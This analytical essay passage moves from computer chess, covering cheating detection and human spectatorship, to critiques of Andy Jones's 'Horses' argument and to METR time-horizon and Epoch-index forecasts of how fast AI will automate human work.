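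The test is also weak at detecting careful cheats. A strong player who asks an engine for one move in each of five games adds at most five matches, which is less than one standard deviation. Honest players who have memorised more engine moves also match more often, so the expected number of matches has to be raised to account for this.

Suspicion of cheating can do damage even without proof. In September 2022 Carlsen lost to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann, withdrew from the tournament and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted to cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person. Chess.com concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games but found no conclusive evidence that he had cheated in person. Niemann sued, and the parties settled in 2023.

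Experts have also lost their standing as judges of good play. Spectators once had to trust a grandmaster's opinion of a move, but can now check it on a phone. Kasparov said that "some kind of respect has disappeared", but that the change had also added interest, because people no longer had to be strong players to follow a game. Nickel warned in 2014 that running engines beside live commentary gave the false impression that everything was known, since several moves are often about equally good and an engine may take a long time to find the best one.

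### Why people still watch people

In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that chess survived because a game's meaning doesn't come from performance alone. He says people enjoy playing, and they follow champions because they know them and admire the effort behind their skill. He compares this with paying for live music when recordings are almost free. He also writes that more people play and watch chess than ever, especially young players and girls, but gives no figures.

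If chess viewers mainly wanted the best moves, they would have switched long ago to engine tournaments, which are free to watch and offer better chess. TCEC has broadcast engine games around the clock for years and has a loyal but specialist following, so *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, a post on Chess.com, exaggerates when it claims that nobody watches engine tournaments. No engine, however, has become a celebrity as Carlsen has.

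Machines attracted large audiences when they played people. Five of the six games between Kasparov and Deep Blue in 1997 sold out, according to Schaeffer and Plaat, and the AlphaGo match drew far more viewers than any contest between engines. But Kasparov thought that such matches were interesting only from about 1994 to 2004, because computers were too weak before then and too strong afterwards. Audiences seem to want both a human contestant and an uncertain result.

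Stafford's explanation fits this pattern if viewers want a human contest that either side could win. It doesn't predict how many people will watch, because Go also offers such contests, yet it has been losing players in Japan. Audiences also don't value human play entirely apart from the machines, since engines now help many of them understand it.

Correspondence chess supports his point about playing for its own sake, since it has few spectators and top-level games rarely produce a winner. Tani could not find 17 qualified people willing to play in the world final that began in December 2024, and started it with 15. Yet 1,086 people entered the ICCF's title-qualifying tournaments in 2024, 6% more than in 2023. The federation awarded 462 new titles in the year to March 2025, up from 347 (Lockwood, Frerichs and Pirš, 2025, *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress*).

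## 2025 and 2026: game curves as an argument about human work

By 2025 Andy Jones, who had measured how strength at Hex grows with computing power, was a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. That summer he gave a five-minute talk about horses, chess and his own job, and in December he posted it on his website as *Horses*. He argued that machines can improve steadily for decades and still overtake their competitors within a few years. He gave four pieces of evidence:

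- Steam engines appeared in about 1700 and improved by 20% a decade for 200 years. Horses were unaffected for the first 120 of those years, but between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.
- Chess programs gained 50 rating points a year for 40 years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%.
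- Spending on AI is growing steadily.
- In 2024 Jones and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. That December Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions that Jones used to get had stopped coming.

He concluded from this that AI would also take over human work suddenly. He hoped people would get the two decades that horses had, but expected "a lot less".

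### Checking the figures

Jones's starting figure of 25 million horses in 1920 covers only farm animals and includes about five million mules. US agricultural censuses counted about 25 million horses and mules on farms in 1920, 19 million in 1930, fewer than 8 million in 1950 and about 3 million in 1959. The number fell by about 60% between 1930 and 1950, and by nearly 90% in the roughly 40 years after 1920.

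Horse numbers did collapse faster in the cities. The website frontpage reproduces a discussion of the talk on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, in which one reader quoted a US census publication. It put the number of city horses at 3.5 million in 1910 and a few hundred thousand in 1930. That is a fall of around 90% in two decades, but it was over by the time the collapse Jones describes began.

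His account of engines is also too simple. The 120 years in which he says engines had no effect on horses end in 1820, a century before the number of farm horses fell. Another reader objected that the internal combustion engine replaced horses, not better steam engines. Someone replied that the internal combustion engine also dates from about 1800 and took most of a century to become useful. Even so, nobody could have predicted when the number of horses would collapse by extending a curve of steam engine efficiency.

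Jones's rate of 50 Elo points a year is too slow for the human's expected score at chess to fall from 90% to 10% in ten years. Under the Elo formula, a player expected to score 90% is rated 382 points above the opponent, so that fall requires a relative change of about 763 points, or 76 a year. At 50 points a year, the human's expected score would fall from about 81% to 19% in a decade, and the fall from 90% to 10% would take about 15 years.

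The starting date is wrong as well, because Deep Junior scored 50% against leading grandmasters at Dortmund in 2000. The world champion's expected score was last near 90% in about 1990, when Deep Thought was roughly 350 points below Kasparov on the international scale. The end date is more accurate. By the end of 2008, Deep Rybka 3's rating implied an expected score of 10% for Kasparov at his peak, or 19% after a correction for stretched engine ratings. The change took nearly twenty years for the best human players, about twice as long as Jones says.

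His general point holds despite these errors, since steady gains in rating do produce a rapid change in results. But the errors matter for his conclusion about how many years people have left, because in both of his historical cases the change took about twice as long as he said.

His own experience is harder to check. Conffab's *Horses* (2025) describes his chart, on which the number of questions that people answered falls gradually, while the number that Claude answered rises sharply from October 2024 and exceeds it by early 2025. The chart doesn't measure the quality of the answers. One Hacker News reader thought it looked like the usage figures for a new feature on a company's internal wiki. But new employees could presumably still ask a colleague and mostly stopped doing so, which suggests they found Claude's answers good enough. They may also have accepted somewhat worse answers because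 Claude replied immediately.

### Is human work like the work of horses?

#### Spending and skill

Jones's chess curve measures skill, but his AI curve measures spending, which can rise every year without achieving much. The best defence of his comparison comes from his own research on Hex, where ten times the compute adds 510 rating points from any starting point on the curve, until play is nearly perfect. If AI in general behaves like that, steady growth in spending should produce steady growth in ability.

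In the November 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that the computing capacity added for AI each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Increasing compute by that factor each year would add about 200 rating points a year at the rate for Hex, and about 90 at the rate for Connect Four. Chess programs gained 50 points a year. But the Hex and Connect Four rates each come from one game and one training method, and nobody has shown that a similar rate applies to office work. Jones's argument therefore needs a direct measure of what AI can do.

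#### Jobs made of many tasks

Answering questions was only part of Jones's job. One Hacker News reader noted that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks about 1,000 occupations. The reader expected AI to take them over at slightly different rates, with further variation within each occupation. Total employment could then change gradually even if AI took over single tasks suddenly. Grace applied the same reasoning to a general AI made of many narrow skills. The tasks that remain can also keep a person useful for a long time, as with the chess players who could still improve on an engine's play about a decade after engines overtook people.

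Bundling can also delay the change and then make it more abrupt. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole job 12% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to 36%, and at 99%, to 82%. One reader described something similar in his own work. He said two Anthropic releases in 2025 increased his use of AI more than any others, although they brought no new kind of ability, only a better interface and more reliability. This reply is weaker where a person can easily check each step, because an unreliable system is then already useful and the person still has something to do.

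#### Price

A chess program overtakes people only by playing better, but an employer also considers cost. Jones says that Claude costs a thousandth of what he does and less per word than the cheapest human labour. Readers objected that word count is a poor measure of value, since AI often writes pages in answer to a simple question. Even if Claude needed ten times as many words as Jones, it would still cost a hundredth as much. A machine can therefore replace someone before it is as good, if the buyer will accept worse work at a much lower price. We can't predict from the chess record when this will happen.

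#### Demand for people

*step changes from steady progress*, a short reply to Jones, points out that people wanted horses only for traction. When traction became cheaper, people bought more engines and no more horses. Human workers, by contrast, can move to other work, and many customers want a human for its own sake. Chess players, for example, kept their audience after machines became stronger. Even horses found a new use in recreation, and a Hacker News reader quoted figures showing their number rising from 4.5 million in 1959 to 7 million in 1968.

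However, most work is unlike professional chess. Spectators pay to watch people compete, while someone who needs a tax return or a repaired program usually doesn't mind who does the work. Work in which the person matters, such as care, teaching or live performance, could grow as other things become cheaper, but it would have to grow enormously to replace the rest. For comparison, the number of horses had recovered to less than a third of the 1920 figure by 1968.

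Readers also argued that humans design the world for their own benefit and horses do not. Voters can tax the owners of machines or forbid some uses of AI. This is a good reason to expect people to fare better than horses, whose owners stopped breeding them. It is a weaker reason to expect employers to keep needing human work, because a government can support people without creating demand for their work.

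#### Delays and ceilings

Another reader thought that engines replaced horses only when fuel was sold everywhere and cars were cheap and reliable, and that this mattered more than efficiency. AI may spread faster because it runs over the internet on computers people already own, but companies still have to reorganise work around it, which can take years.

All these comparisons also assume that AI will eventually pass people at the work in question. Chess left plenty of room to play better than the best human. A reader said that whether other work does too is "the entire question at this point". Someone replied that AI need not end up far ahead, because even a small advantage makes switching to it easy to justify.

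### One kind of progress on two scales

Two measures have largely replaced spending as evidence in this argument. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time, and progress on it looks nearly linear. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks an AI can complete, and progress on its chart looks exponential.

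METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experts to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human's time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *b* is the steepness of the curve, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, a model with a five-hour horizon has a 20% chance of completing a 20-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 75-minute task. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

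This is the Elo formula in another form, with the logarithm of the task's length in place of the opponent's rating. The logarithm of the model's horizon corresponds to the model's own rating, and the horizon itself corresponds to a player's odds. So a model whose ability rises steadily on a rating-like scale has an exponentially growing horizon, just as a steadily improving chess program has exponentially growing odds against a fixed opponent. The two charts can therefore show the same progress but leave opposite impressions.

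The choice of scale matters most when someone describes a single advance as large or small. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The gain in hours was larger than all earlier AI research had produced, although it amounted to one and a quarter doublings.

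Each reading is only partly correct. Hours are a meaningful unit, but the time a person needs can grow very quickly as tasks get harder, so a task twice as long may not require twice the ability. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, so a score of 174 does not mean 5% more ability than 166. Chess ratings avoid much of this difficulty because a rating difference predicts the results of games, which are what players care about. Neither AI scale measures the value of the work, which is what an employer cares about.

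#### How reliable the horizons are

METR's chart treats every doubling of the time horizon as an equal step. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by fitting a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for the AIs, while longer ones became steadily harder. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Progress would appear to accelerate on the chart while the best models crossed the two-to-30-minute range, even if they were improving at a constant rate.

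ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined uncertainty in the human times. Some tasks had few successful human attempts, and others had none, so METR relied on estimates. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, and the available data could not show whether it did.

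#### No human line

In chess, a forecaster could extend the programs' curve until it met the champion's rating. These AI measures have no equivalent target. Epoch's index ranks models against benchmarks and has no fixed score for the best human worker. METR measures in human time, so people don't have a single position on its scale.

METR gives three reasons why a horizon of eight hours, the length of a working day, does not mean that AI can automate jobs. The human times come from people new to the task, who are slower than an employee who knows the project. The tasks cover only a few fields, and METR expects horizons for all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and less clear goals. Even within METR's own tasks, length is only a rough guide to difficulty. GPT-5, with a horizon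 of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third.

### Latest values and what they imply

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, a record that Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October, Epoch scored Fable 5.1 at 166, so differences of a point or two mean little. The overall score also hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

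METR warned on its page in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little more than threefold under METR's earlier estimate of seven months per doubling.

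The table extends both rates from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026. A working month here means 167 hours, and a working year means 2,000.

| Length of task for a person | Date if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | July 2027 | early 2028 |
| One working year | summer 2028 | early 2030 |
| Ten working years | mid-2029 | early 2032 |

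If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the dates move by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. The choice of doubling time therefore matters more than the exact starting horizon. Like the chess forecasts that assumed a fixed gain per ply, this calculation is simple but depends on the rate holding well beyond the data.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that people repeatedly post the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. It quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top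 experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main new evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

### Should forecasters extend the curves?

#### Arguments for extending them

Recent forecasts based on these trends have tended to be too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon any model would reach on software tasks by the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly under 20 hours. She raised her central guess to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. A horizon of a working week in November is close to the top of her main range, though METR had changed its set of tasks by then.

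*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, reported that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because much of the recent growth had come from reinforcement learning and developers could not keep raising its share of their computing budgets for long. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November.

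AI may also be speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors on their own, less than a year away.

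Game programs offer no good precedent for this feedback. Stronger chess engines did not write their successors, so chess curves don't include it. The evidence for it is still limited because it comes from one company. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling part from the public report.

#### Arguments against

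Naam's main objection is that benchmark horizons are much longer than those AI achieves in real work. He compared them with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal tasks. For the same models at 80% success, the horizons he derived from Epoch's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For 1 September 2026, the derived horizon of the best models was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

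Part of that gap may come from the 80% standard. If a quarter of real requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no system can reach 80%. Naam lists this among the criticisms he has received, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. METR's own warnings also give reason to expect a large gap in level. Naam's evidence about growth is more damaging to the forecasts. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extended curves predicted, although that period is short and the evidence covers only one company.

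Tests of judgment gave similar results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate them. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees, although two of them led Epoch's own index.

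Newsroom America gives a likely reason. Reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and less well where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Games are the extreme case, since a program can play millions of them and the result of each is available immediately. Game curves should therefore be a better guide to work with quick, clear results than to choosing a research direction or managing people.

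An older essay, *The AI Progress Paradox*, argued more generally that solving one part of a problem shows how much is left, so estimates based on recent successes tend to be too optimistic. For example, people assumed that a machine would have to think in order to play chess, until programs that could do little else played it well. The essay predicted that human-level AI would take decades, but allowed that AI might master particular tasks unexpectedly quickly. Its argument applies to broad goals such as "human-level AI", and less to a defined piece of work such as answering new employees' questions.

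#### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

AI's current failures at judgment are weak evidence about when it will succeed. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI already does passably, but thinks it badly underestimates progress on the rest. A 2016 table of what AI could do did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions. Similarly, the handicap results in Go from 2012 to 2015 gave no sign of the progress that neural networks were about to bring.

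Erdil applies this to a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In that forecast, language models could affect about 20% of US work, weighted by wages, and automation would be worth its cost for about 23% of that, or 4.6% of the total. Savings of around 15% on those tasks would raise output by less than 1% over ten years. Erdil considers the forecast reasonable for a cheaper and better version of the AI of 2024, but wrong for a decade in which AI will learn to do other things.

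Erdil prefers to start from the human brain, which shows that the necessary abilities are possible. By his estimates, AI developers can already match the brain's computing speed and the amount of computation a person performs by the age of 30, but they lack an equally efficient way of learning. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and people had used perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ in their own search. Erdil assumed that the number needed was equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude in between. He expected the total used to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude and give up to a 20% chance of finding such a method by then. He halved that to allow for errors in the model, then added that the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing power.

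Unlike the trend lines, this calculation has a human reference point. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, and Erdil's only support for that assumption is the lack of a better way to narrow the range.
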